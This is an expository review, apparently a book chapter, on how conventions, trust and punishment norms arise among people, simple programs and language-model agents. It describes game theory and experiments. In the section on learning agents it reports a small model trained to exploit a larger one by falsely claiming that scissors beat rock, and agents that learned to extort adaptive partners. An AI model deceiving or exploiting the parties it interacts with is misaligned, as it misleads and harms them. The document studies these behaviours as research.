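In these simulations, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) put the same simulated agents on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, where each could meet only its neighbours. Excluding the two Llama pairs that had failed to settle, the same word won most runs on every network in 40 of the remaining 42 combinations of model and word pair.

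Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. When any agent could meet any other, "she" beat "he" in 95 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with more. When each agent had exactly four neighbours, "he" won 71 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with 100,000. The direction of a collective bias can thus depend on which agents can meet as well as on the model.

Agents took up to twelve times as long to agree on the sparsest network, though Llama did not follow this pattern consistently. Connections had a greater effect on how well a convention resisted a committed minority. On the network with the most uneven connections, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3 per cent if they held the best-connected positions, 16 per cent if they were placed at random, and 35 per cent if they held the least-connected positions.

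Every population in these three studies consisted of copies of one model. Ashery and colleagues left mixed populations to future work, and the results for single models don't show what would happen if agents that lean towards "her" had to coordinate with agents that lean towards "his".

### Agreement without a reward

Agents can also converge when nothing in the prompt rewards it. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families on a choice between two meaningless labels, such as "k" and "z". Each group started evenly split between the labels. The experimenters then picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of the other agents' current choices, and asked which label it would support. The agents had no memory, earned no points and were not told to agree. The experimenters randomly swapped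 the labels during the run to cancel out any bias toward a particular letter.

Most models tended to follow the majority. If *m* is the share of the group supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second, the probability that an agent chooses the first option is roughly

*P*(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh(β*m*)]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the *majority force*. Suppose the group is split 60 to 40, so that *m* is 0.2. With β = 3, an agent joins the majority 77 per cent of the time, and the majority grows. With β = 1, it does so just under 60 per cent of the time, so the lead stops growing. Below 1, the group drifts back towards an even split.

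Complete agreement requires a stronger force in a larger group. With β = 2, an agent facing a unanimous group still picks the other option about 1.8 per cent of the time, which means roughly one dissenter on average in a group of 50 and 18 in a group of 1,000. To keep the average at about one, β must be roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

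For most models, the force also weakened as the group grew, so each had a group size beyond which agreement became very unlikely. The researchers estimated this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the force needed for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. There are fewer measurements of how long agreement took in groups that large, with only one run of GPT-4 Turbo at 1,000 agents.

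The study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that it shows a basic ingredient of coordination, not an ability to work together on complex tasks. The agents did not have to divide work, for example, or resist a mistaken majority.

The size limit may depend on how much agents have to read. De Marzo's agents had to read a list that grew with the group, whereas agents in the naming game, where larger groups usually still agreed, see five past encounters whatever the group's size. The limit may also be specific to older models. *Science Advances* published results for models from 2023 and 2024, while *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports measurements for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500. For these models, the majority force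 stayed about the same or rose slightly as groups grew.

### How much the payoffs explain

Anagnou and Salge object that the result of the naming-game experiments is built into the design. The prompt rewards matching, and formal models had already shown that such payoffs produce conventions, so a convention among language models is not very surprising.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, add that the models may be reproducing material about such games from their training data. The researchers described the game to 14 models and asked what it was. Most identified it as a coordination game and answered that the best move after a success is to repeat it, though they were less reliable at predicting how the game would end.

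The original researchers argue in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that neither a desire for points nor knowledge of the game gives an agent a reason to prefer M to Q, because the payoffs are the same for every name. Neither factor can explain why different models favour different names. The researchers also asked several models whether they were facing one opponent or a population, and all of them answered one opponent. Repeating the first successful name works well against one opponent, but in a population it could leave different pairs stuck on different names.

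This answer is convincing for collective bias, because the payoffs don't contain the bias or its direction. It is less convincing for agreement itself, which the payoffs do encourage. De Marzo's experiment offers some support, since its agents converged without any payoff. However, following a visible majority is easier than finding a common name through private encounters.

A later replication suggests that agents may also agree because they tend to pick the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the game on twelve small open-weight models, including versions of Qwen3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, with 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five. Ten of the models formed conventions in at least 90 per cent of runs. Six did so as early as the test could detect, and in the five of these whose records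 survived, all of the first 20 interactions were matches on the first name in the list.

Every agent had seen the names in the same order, unlike in the original experiment. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own shuffled list, those five models needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50, but each still settled on one name across its runs. The agents had started with a shared preference for a name as well as for the top of the list, so they had less to negotiate. Even the slowest model converged about twice as fast as the classic naming game.

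Rewarding mismatches instead of matches did not reverse the result, which suggests that some of these models converge whether or not they are rewarded for it. Seemingly minor changes to the prompt had more effect. Phi-3 formed conventions in 90 per cent of runs when a sentence described the agent's character, and in none when a table gave the same information. Llama 3.1 8B never formed one under the standard prompt, but always did when the prompt described the agent as self-interested.

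## Trust between two partners who may meet again

In the naming game, neither player can gain by cheating the other. Trust is harder to explain, because the agent that goes first can end up worse off than if it had done nothing. In 1995, Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe measured how much money people would risk on a stranger's honesty.

### The trust game

Berg and colleagues gave two players $10 each. The first chose how much to send to the second, and the experimenters tripled that amount. The second then chose how much to send back. Each pair played once, and not even the experimenters could tell who had made which decision. Players therefore couldn't rely on reputations, contracts or threats.

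In *The Impact of Financial Histories on Individuals and Societies*, a replication of the experiment, Jiang, Lunawat and Shapiro (2015) explain that a second player who cares only about money should keep everything. A first player who foresees this sends nothing. Each then leaves with $10, although sending everything would have raised their combined total from $20 to $40.

According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, an online summary of the experiment, 30 of the 32 first players sent something and five sent all $10. On average, first players sent $5.16 and got back $4.66, a loss of 50 cents. But of the 28 second players whose partners had sent more than $1, 12 returned $1 or nothing, while another 12 returned more than their partner had sent.

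Berg and colleagues then showed a summary of these results to 28 new pairs before they played. The average amount sent hardly changed, at $5.36, but the average amount returned rose to $6.46, so senders now got back more than they sent on average. The rise in returns was only weakly significant.

Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, argue that this game measures willingness to take risks blindly, since the players are anonymous and meet once. Studying how trust builds up requires a game in which the same partners meet again.

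### How repetition makes cooperation pay

Suppose that after each round of the donation game, Ann and Bob play another with probability *w*, so they play 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average. Bob plays *tit-for-tat*, which means he helps in the first round and then copies what Ann did in the previous round. Tit-for-tat is a form of direct reciprocity, which means helping a partner because they helped you or may help you later.

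If Ann always helps, she earns *b* − *c* in every round. If she always refuses, she earns *b* once and nothing after that. Helping is at least as good when

(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) ≥ *b*, which simplifies to *w* ≥ *c*/*b*.

Ann gives up *c* to help Bob now, and with probability *w* there is another round in which he returns help worth *b*. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, helping is at least as good for Ann as refusing if the chance of another round is at least one third. If it is one half, she expects 4 points from always helping and 3 from always refusing. If it is one quarter, she expects about 2.7 from helping and still gets 3 from refusing. The same condition applies if she refuses once and then helps again, because she saves *c* now but loses *b* in the next round, if there is one.

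The argument depends on the players not knowing which round will be the last. If both know that it is round ten, neither has a reason to help in that round. Nothing they do in round nine can then change what happens in round ten, so they have no reason to help in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this *backward induction*.

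Tit-for-tat also needs enough partners who reciprocate. Suppose *w* is 0.9 and everyone plays either tit-for-tat or constant refusal. Two tit-for-tat players earn 20 points each. When a tit-for-tat player meets a refuser, it loses 1 point and the refuser gains 3. Two refusers earn nothing. If a share *x* of the population plays tit-for-tat, those players average 21*x* − 1 and refusers average 3*x*. Tit-for-tat does better only if *x* is above one eighteenth, or about 6 per cent, so a small group of tit-for-tat players could spread among refusers, but a single tit-for-tat player would fail.

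People cooperate more with a partner they will meet again. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues in which people played 100 rounds. They cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent of the time when their partners kept changing.

### Axelrod's tournaments

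Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs that would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. He received 14 entries and added a program that chose at random. The simplest entry, Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat, scored the most points overall. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, which drew 62 entries. Many of them were designed with the first result in mind, but tit-for-tat won again.

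Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner within a match, because each of its defections repays an earlier one by its partner. It won on total points by sustaining cooperation with many partners, while programs that tried to exploit others often ended up in mutual defection. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties: it never defected first, it retaliated immediately, it forgave a partner who returned to cooperation, and it was easy for others to recognise.

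A program's rank depended on which other programs entered. Axelrod calculated that a more forgiving program, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. Someone submitted it to the second, where it came 24th because some of the new entries exploited its tolerance of single defections.

### When partners make mistakes

Tit-for-tat works badly when players make mistakes. Suppose Ann and Bob both play it and Ann refuses once by mistake. In the next round Bob refuses, while Ann helps because Bob helped the round before. They then take turns refusing until another mistake either restores cooperation or leaves them both refusing. In a long game with rare mistakes, each ends up helping only half the time, and their average payoff falls from 2 points a round to 1.

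*Generous tit-for-tat* solves this by sometimes helping a partner who has just refused. If it does so too often, however, the partner gains more by refusing. If Bob overlooks a refusal with probability *q*, Ann's help raises his chance of helping next time from *q* to 1, so helping is worthwhile for her only if *w*(1 − *q*)*b* ≥ *c*. With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *w* = 0.9, Bob can forgive up to 63 per cent of refusals before Ann would do better by always refusing. In simulations that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published in 1992, tit-for-tat first displaced a population of defectors, and a more generous version then replaced it.

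Nowak and Sigmund proposed another solution in 1993, called *win-stay, lose-shift*. An agent repeats its last action if it received help and switches if it didn't. Suppose Ann and Bob both use this rule, and Ann refuses to help by mistake. Bob still helped her that round, so she refuses again. Bob received no help, so he switches to refusing. Now neither has received help, so both switch back to helping.

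This rule is easier to exploit than tit-for-tat. Against someone who always refuses, a player following it helps every second round. Constant refusal therefore does better than helping unless *w* is at least *c*/(*b* − *c*), which is one half in the example, compared with one third for tit-for-tat.

### Why cooperation is not the only stable outcome

These conditions allow cooperation to last but don't guarantee that it will arise. Two players who always refuse to help each other are also in equilibrium, however likely they are to meet again, because neither gains by helping a partner who won't reciprocate. The *folk theorem*, a standard result about repeated games, implies that there are infinitely many equilibria when the players are likely enough to meet again.

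Some of these equilibria are very unequal. Suppose Bob helps in every round and Ann in every second round, and each will stop helping for good if the other breaks the pattern. Ann averages 2.5 points a round and Bob only 0.5, but if the game is likely to continue for long enough, Bob still does better by keeping to the pattern than by breaking it. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described *extortionate* strategies, in which a player rewards a partner for cooperating more but always takes a larger share of the gains. As with the choice of restaurant, something besides the payoffs has to determine which equilibrium a pair reaches.

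### Trust as checking less often

An agent playing tit-for-tat has to know what its partner did, which can take effort to find out. A buyer might need to examine goods to tell whether they are genuine, and the internal workings of an AI system may be hard to inspect. Han and colleagues therefore model trust as a decision to check less. In their model, each check lowers an agent's payoff, and a tit-for-tat player checks in every round.

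A *trust-based cooperator* starts by playing tit-for-tat. Once its partner's cooperative moves outnumber the partner's defections by a set margin, it cooperates and in most rounds doesn't check what the partner did. If an occasional check reveals a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game. A *trust-based defector* cooperates until it has earned trust and then always defects.

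In the standard version of the model, *b* is 2, *c* is 1 and each check deducts 0.25 points from the checking agent's score. Trust takes three rounds to establish, after which the agent checks one round in four. Over 50 rounds, two tit-for-tat players each earn 37.5 points after these deductions, while two trust-based cooperators each earn about 46.

How often a trusting agent checks also determines whether its partner gains by betraying it. With one check in four rounds, a trust-based defector can betray its partner for about four rounds before the partner finds out. It earns 8 points in those rounds instead of 4, then loses the benefits of cooperation for the rest of the game. If the partner checked only one round in 100, betrayal would earn about 75 points over the last 47 rounds, compared with 47 for continuing to cooperate. Betrayal and cooperation earn the same when the partner checks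 roughly one round in 30.

Han and colleagues had these strategies compete in a population where agents imitate successful others. Trust-based cooperation was the most common strategy when checking lowered an agent's payoff by up to about 0.3. When checking lowered it much more, agents that always defect took over. High stakes favoured trust-based defectors if the games were short, because there were too few rounds for reciprocity to make up for a very profitable betrayal. Trust could even reduce cooperation when checking lowered payoffs only slightly, because defectors could exploit careless agents in a way that tit-for-tat would have prevented.

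Checking less often can also protect cooperation from accidents. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, point out that a trusting agent doesn't notice a mistake made between two checks, whereas the same mistake ends steady cooperation between two tit-for-tat players. Their measure of trust depends only on whether an agent checks, so researchers can apply it to people, simple programs and language models.

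*Trust or Check?* (2026) uses this approach to model people who use AI systems and the developers who build them. In the model, developers tended to provide safe systems when users could check them easily and the punishment for unsafe behaviour was meaningful. The model includes regulators only through the size of that punishment.

### Why learning agents defect, and how they can stop

People wrote the strategies described so far, but Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, examined which strategies reinforcement-learning agents discover for themselves. The agents played a donation game with *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, with two points subtracted from each agent's payoff every round. They valued each round at 0.96 times the one before, which has the same effect as a 96 per cent chance of continuing. Cooperation can be an equilibrium in this game when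 that chance is at least 50 per cent, so it could be one here.

Pairs of ordinary learners nevertheless averaged −1.98 points a round, almost exactly the −2 that each agent gets when both defect. Each agent adjusted its own behaviour as though its partner's would stay fixed. At the start, partners act more or less at random and don't reciprocate, so defecting scores higher. Once both have learned to defect, neither encounters cooperation, so neither can learn to return it. Independent learners don't always end up defecting. Simulated pricing programs, for example, have learned to keep prices high together.

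Foerster and colleagues changed what each agent tries to maximise. An ordinary learner improves *V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂), its expected reward given the numbers *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ that determine the two agents' behaviour. An agent using their method, called LOLA, instead improves

*V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂ + Δ*θ*₂)

where Δ*θ*₂ is the change its partner is about to make by learning. That change depends partly on *θ*₁, so the agent can influence what its partner learns. If it responds to cooperation with cooperation and to defection with defection, its partner learns that cooperating pays. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, close to the −1 for full cooperation, and mostly played tit-for-tat.

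The original LOLA method needs access to the partner's parameters. In a more complex game, agents that had to estimate them from behaviour cooperated less reliably. LOLA also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, and *COLA* (2022) points out that this is wrong whenever two LOLA agents meet. Nor does LOLA guarantee equal payoffs. Against an ordinary learner, a LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and its partner −1.54. Both did better than under mutual defection, but the LOLA agent gained more.

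Language models can fall into the same trap even though they often start out cooperative. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by ordinary reinforcement learning in three two-player dilemmas, and all the models learned to play greedily. A trained Qwen 2.5 7B also learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running at low reasoning effort. In a game where rock-paper-scissors hands determined who valued some coins more, the small model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger one gave way.

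Piche and colleagues then added a rule that reinforces actions that benefit the partner when the agent has been doing well, and discourages them when it has been doing badly. With this rule, Qwen 2.5 7B usually learned to cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors. A new agent trained to maximise its own reward against this one also learned to cooperate. But two of the eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and the method didn't work on Olmo 3 7B. It also requires access to the partner's rewards during training. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that language-model agents can influence a partner that is still learning, for selfish as well as cooperative ends.

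*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports cooperation without any such rule. Its agents were small neural networks that could adapt to a partner *in context*, meaning they responded to the history of the current game without changing their weights. Each agent played half its 100-round games against another learner and half against fixed strategies chosen at random, and was not told which kind of partner it had.

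The researchers traced the result through three steps:

1. Agents that faced many different strategies learned to work out what their partner was doing and adapt within a single game.
2. This made them vulnerable. A new agent trained against one of these adaptive agents learned to extort it, using its willingness to adapt to draw out more cooperation than it gave.
3. When two extortionate agents trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both became more cooperative.

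Without the varied partners, the agents learned to defect. They also defected when the researchers told them at the start who they were playing, perhaps because they then had less reason to respond to what their partner did.

Weis and colleagues suggest that this could extend to large language models, which already adapt in context and train on varied material. That remains uncertain, because their experiments covered only one game and small networks. The models that Piche and colleagues trained could also adapt in context, but ordinary training made them greedy even when they played against earlier versions of themselves, possibly because those versions were not varied enough.

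### Language models in repeated games

Studies show that existing language models differ widely in how they behave. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in April 2026. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompt stated that there would be ten rounds and listed all previous moves. The table shows how often three of the models cooperated.

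| Model | Overall | In the last round | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | under 2.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 behaved much like a tit-for-tat player, while GPT-5 Nano defected almost regardless of what its partner did. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated less often after its partner cooperated (14 per cent of the time) than after its partner defected (22 per cent). In trust games, the models' scores on an index of trust ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. Human senders typically pass on about half their money.

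A developer's new model may cooperate much more or much less than the one before it. Cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 per cent for GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since replaced these too.

The overall cooperation rates aren't perfectly comparable. Affonso tested the largest models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, only against fixed strategies and only once in each combination, while smaller models such as GPT-5 Nano also played one another. The difference in partners can't explain the whole gap, since GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated even after its partner had cooperated.

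The last round tests backward induction. People tend to cooperate less as the end approaches, and Affonso puts their usual last-round rate at 10 to 20 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten, as if it cooperated only while a partner could still retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed well above the human rate in the last round. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may not be applying backward induction here. Its cooperation fell from nearly 100 per cent in the first round, but some of its partners always defected, so much of that decline could be retaliation rather than a response to the approaching end.

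Smaller open models often fail to adjust to whether they keep the same partner. Gao and Raffo repeated the comparison between fixed and changing partners with five of these models over 100 rounds. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated every time in both conditions, and Falcon 7B and Gemma 7B nearly always did. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini MoE cooperated more when partners changed, the reverse of what people do. The study was small, and the agents with changing partners actually played against a program without memory, so it is weak evidence about any particular model.

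*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell a generous partner from an extortionate one over 30 rounds. Qwen3 8B cooperated 53 percentage points more with the generous partners, and a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 33 points more. Olmo 3 7B Think, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B hardly distinguished between the two kinds of partner. Llama became more cooperative after a partner exploited it.

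Judging by its written reasoning, Qwen3 defected partly because it often calculated the expected payoff for only a single round and found that defecting was better whatever the partner did. That reasoning is correct for a game played once, but it ignores how the partner will respond in later rounds. Jung and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt saying that the best choice for one round might not produce the highest total score. The gap between Qwen3's cooperation with generous and extortionate partners then grew from 53 to 80 percentage points, but the added sentence did not help Llama.

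## Punishment of norm-breakers, and of those who fail to punish

Between two partners, withholding help is enough punishment, because only the offender loses by it. In a larger group that shares the benefits of everyone's effort, an agent that stops contributing in protest hurts everybody, and the others may mistake the protest for cheating and stop contributing too. A group does better if its members can punish the rule-breaker without hurting the others, but then some members have to accept a loss to do the punishing.

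### Axelrod's norms game

Axelrod (1986), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, simulated this problem with 20 agents, who each get one chance to defect per round. A defector gains 3 points (the temptation, *T* = 3) and takes 1 point from each of the other 19 agents (the hurt, *H* = −1). If all 20 defect, each gains 3 points and loses 19, so they all end up worse off than if nobody had defected.

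Each chance to defect comes with a known probability *S*, drawn at random between 0 and 1, that any given agent will see the defection. An agent that sees it can punish the defector, who then loses 9 points (*P* = −9), but the punisher also loses 2 points (*E* = −2).

Each agent's strategy consists of two traits, which start at random values between 0 and 1. An agent defects whenever its *boldness* is higher than *S*. Its *vengefulness* is the probability that it punishes a defection it has seen. Each generation lasts four rounds. Agents that score at least one standard deviation above the average then leave two offspring, those at least one standard deviation below leave none, and the rest leave one. Occasional mutations change an offspring's traits.

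If every agent were fully vengeful, defecting would rarely be worthwhile. When *S* is one half, for example, a defector would gain 3 points and expect to lose about 86. But an agent loses 2 points when it punishes, while the whole group benefits from the deterrence. An agent with no vengefulness gets the same protection and keeps its 2 points. It is a second-order free rider, meaning an agent that follows a norm but leaves others to enforce it. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe punishers as providing a public good, which cooperators who don't punish can exploit. As these free riders spread, defecting becomes safer and boldness rises.

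Axelrod ran the simulation five times for 100 generations and got three quite different outcomes, but concluded that the norm against defecting would usually collapse. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the model and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The norm almost always collapsed, which confirmed Axelrod's conclusion.

### Adding a metanorm

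Axelrod proposed a metanorm as a remedy, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish a violation. In his second game, an agent that sees a defection and ignores it risks "metapunishment" from the 18 agents other than itself and the defector. Each of them has the same probability *S* of noticing the lapse as of noticing the defection, and punishes a lapse it notices with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. As with ordinary punishment, the punisher loses 2 points and the punished agent loses 9. An agent that ignores a defection still saves 2 points, but can now lose up to 162.

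Axelrod again ran five simulations of 100 generations, and this time the norm became established in all of them. He concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough. In Galan and Izquierdo's 1,000 runs, the norm was also in place in almost all populations after 100 generations, but it collapsed in more and more of them as the runs continued, until most had no norm.

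The simulation's starting conditions made no difference in the long run. *Axelrod's metanorms models*, a technical note, explains that mutation could in principle turn any population into any other in a single step, so the share of time a population spends in each state settles to a fixed value, as in Young's adaptive play.

### Why rare violations weaken the norm

The norm's weakness comes from how rarely agents break it. Suppose that everyone is fully vengeful and one agent has a chance to defect. If it does, it gains 3 points and expects 19 × 9 × *S* points of punishment, for a total of 3 − 171*S*. Each of the others loses 1 point from the defection and expects to spend 2*S* on punishing it, for a total of −1 − 2*S*. The number of offspring an agent leaves depends on how it does compared with the others, and the difference is

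(3 − 171*S*) − (−1 − 2*S*) = 4 − 169*S*

Defecting therefore pays only when *S* is below 4/169, or about 2.4 per cent. Agents with higher boldness also defect when too many others are likely to see them, while those with lower boldness miss profitable chances to defect. Galan and Izquierdo show that if the traits can take any value, only two states can resist a single mutant. In one, everyone is fully vengeful and has a boldness of 4/169, and in the other, everyone always defects and nobody punishes.

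When boldness is this low, agents defect only when others are very unlikely to notice. An agent that sees a defection is then just as unlikely to get caught ignoring it. Ignoring it saves 2 points and brings an expected metapunishment of 18 × 9 × *S*, or 162*S*, so ignoring it scores better than punishing whenever *S* is below about 1.2 per cent. At a boldness of 4/169, roughly half of all defections happen below that level. Vengefulness controls both punishment and metapunishment, so if it falls a little, metapunishment becomes rarer too. Ignoring defections then scores better even at higher values of *S*, so vengefulness falls further and boldness rises.

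Vengefulness can also decline by chance. A population with an established norm often goes for some time without any defections. During that time vengeful and forgiving agents get the same score, so nothing stops vengefulness from drifting. When a mutant eventually defects, too few agents may still be willing to punish it.

This explains why a norm in this model can be easier to maintain when agents are more tempted to break it. When Galan and Izquierdo raised the temptation from 3 points to 10, the norm became more stable and survived in almost all runs. The advantage of defecting becomes 11 − 169*S*, which raises the stable boldness to 11/169, or 6.5 per cent. Agents now defect more often and more visibly, so those that ignore a defection are more likely to get caught. Ignoring a defection therefore benefits an agent for only about a fifth of defections, instead of half.

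When Galan and Izquierdo cut metapunishment to a tenth of its size, so that the punisher lost 0.2 points and the punished agent lost 0.9, the norm quickly collapsed. An agent that ignores a defection then expects to lose only 16.2*S* points, which is more than the 2 points it would lose by punishing only if *S* is above 12 per cent. But in a fully vengeful population, agents have no reason to defect when *S* is above 2.4 per cent, so whenever they do have a reason to defect, *S* is too low for punishing to be worthwhile.

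Galan and Izquierdo consider the smaller figure more realistic. They cite Toshio Yamagishi and Nobuyuki Takahashi's remark that people may grumble at someone who is late for a meeting, but seldom at colleagues who don't complain about the lateness. In Axelrod's version, an agent could gain at most 3 points a round by defecting, but could lose up to 3,078 through metapunishment.

Other seemingly minor choices affected the outcome. The norm collapsed sooner with a lower mutation rate, which gave vengefulness more time to drift before a mutant tested it. It also collapsed in almost every run when the researchers filled each new generation by repeatedly comparing two random agents and copying the higher scorer. Galan and Izquierdo suspect that the norm couldn't last if agents could be keen to punish defectors but unwilling to metapunish, although other work on the model disputes this.

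### How punishment can support almost any rule

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed a similar problem mathematically in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992). One of their strategies is the *moralist*, who cooperates and punishes defectors, anyone who fails to punish defectors, and anyone who fails to punish those non-punishers.

A simplified calculation shows why a group of moralists is stable. Suppose that a group has *n* members, that following a rule costs each of them *c*, and that each punishment takes *p* from its target. Someone who breaks the rule saves *c* but receives punishment from everyone else, so the rule is stable if

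(*n* − 1)*p* > *c*

In a group of ten with *c* = 5 and *p* = 1, a rule-breaker saves 5 points but loses 9. The group also punishes members who fail to punish, so second-order free riding leaves them worse off too. Moralists rarely have to punish anyone, since almost nobody breaks the rule.

This condition doesn't depend on whether the rule benefits the group. Moralists could maintain a rule that everyone must share food as easily as one that requires people to fight a duel after an insult or follow a painful custom that helps nobody. A rule may also harm outsiders, as when companies keep prices high by starting a price war against any competitor that undercuts them.

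This calculation assumes that everyone sees every violation. In Axelrod's game, agents can break the rule or fail to enforce it when others are unlikely to notice, so the norm is more fragile there.

The condition explains how a rule can last, but not how it gets started. A single moralist in a group of rule-breakers would have to bear the losses from punishing all of them, with little or no help. Henrich and Boyd, citing the 1992 analysis, explain that without a metanorm, punishers can spread at first if they personally gain more from punishing than they lose by it. But they can't become more than moderately common, because others can benefit from the deterrence without contributing to it.

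### Experiments with people

In 2002, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested whether people would punish free riders even when they had nothing to gain from it. Their participants played a *public goods game*, in which each member of a group decides how much money to put into a shared pot. The experimenters increase the total and divide it equally, so the group earns most if everyone contributes, but each member earns more by keeping their own money. Fehr and Gächter changed the groups every round, so punishers couldn't benefit if the people they punished contributed more later. Many participants still paid to punish low contributors, and contributions were higher when punishment was possible. In *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, Bowles and Gintis cite this experiment as evidence that many people are inclined to punish those who break norms that benefit the group, even when the punishers lose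 more than they gain.

If so, people may not need a metanorm to motivate them. But the same disposition can work against cooperation. In 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter reported on a public goods game with punishment, which they ran in cities around the world. In some cities, participants often punished people who had contributed more than they had, possibly in revenge for earlier punishment. Where this was common, the option to punish did little to increase cooperation. The results fit Boyd and Richerson's point that punishment can support behaviour other than cooperation.

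Punishment also destroys wealth. In a common version of the game, spending 1 token takes 3 from the target, which leaves the group 4 tokens poorer. The group therefore gains only if the threat of punishment is usually enough to deter offenders. Some alternatives may destroy less wealth, such as excluding offenders identified through gossip.

The effect of punishment may also depend on whether offenders understand what it is for. *Punish and Voice*, a 2013 study with human participants, reports that punishment increases cooperation when players combine it with a message about the norm. People may also need to learn how to punish. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) notes that metanorms differ substantially between societies and examines whether people learn rules for punishing new offences by watching how others respond to familiar ones.

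### How pointless rules can help learning agents

Reinforcement-learning agents have to learn both to follow rules and to enforce them. Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, using agents that foraged for berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison took effect after a delay, so agents found it hard to learn which berry had harmed them. They learned to avoid the poisonous berry better when eating it was taboo, meaning that other agents punished those who ate it.

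The researchers then added a second taboo, against eating a harmless berry. This rule had no direct benefit, yet the agents' overall returns rose further. Koster and colleagues attribute the rise to the extra practice agents got at punishing violations, which helped them learn to enforce the useful taboo too.

More frequent violations also strengthened enforcement when Galan and Izquierdo raised the temptation to defect in Axelrod's model, but for a different reason. In that model, violations expose agents that fail to punish, while in the berry experiment they give agents more opportunities to learn. The experimenters chose both taboos in the berry experiment, so its results concern how agents learn to enforce a rule rather than how a group comes to have one.

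### Language models in the norms game

*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) adapted Axelrod's game for seven agents, all running a January 2024 version of GPT-4. Each agent took a test worth about 50 points and could gain about 30 more by cheating. The experimenters then announced the scores and revealed who had cheated. In the discussion that followed, agents took turns to speak, and a speaker could give up 20 points to take 90 from another agent. Each agent's prompt gave it scores out of seven for boldness and vengefulness.

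Agents punished most in groups where both traits were high, but even these groups varied over ten repetitions. In one repetition everybody punished everybody else, and in two others nobody punished at all. In two repetitions where almost everyone had cheated, the other agents punished those that had punished cheating, whom they judged to be disrupting order. In two more, a cheater retaliated against an honest agent that had punished another cheater.

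Horiguchi and colleagues describe this as a type of metanorm. But Axelrod's metanorm targets agents that fail to punish violations, whereas these agents punished the punishers. If anything, they maintained a norm of tolerating cheating, which is closer to the "anything else" in Boyd and Richerson's title. The design may have encouraged this, because the payoffs the researchers list don't include any harm to others from cheating. A group would therefore have earned the most if everyone had cheated and nobody had punished.

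The researchers also let the traits evolve by copying agents with high scores. Over 40 generations, average boldness and vengefulness circled around middling values. In another experiment, they replaced the numbers with short personality descriptions, which the model rephrased each generation. Cheating became common in one of the five runs and quickly disappeared in two others.

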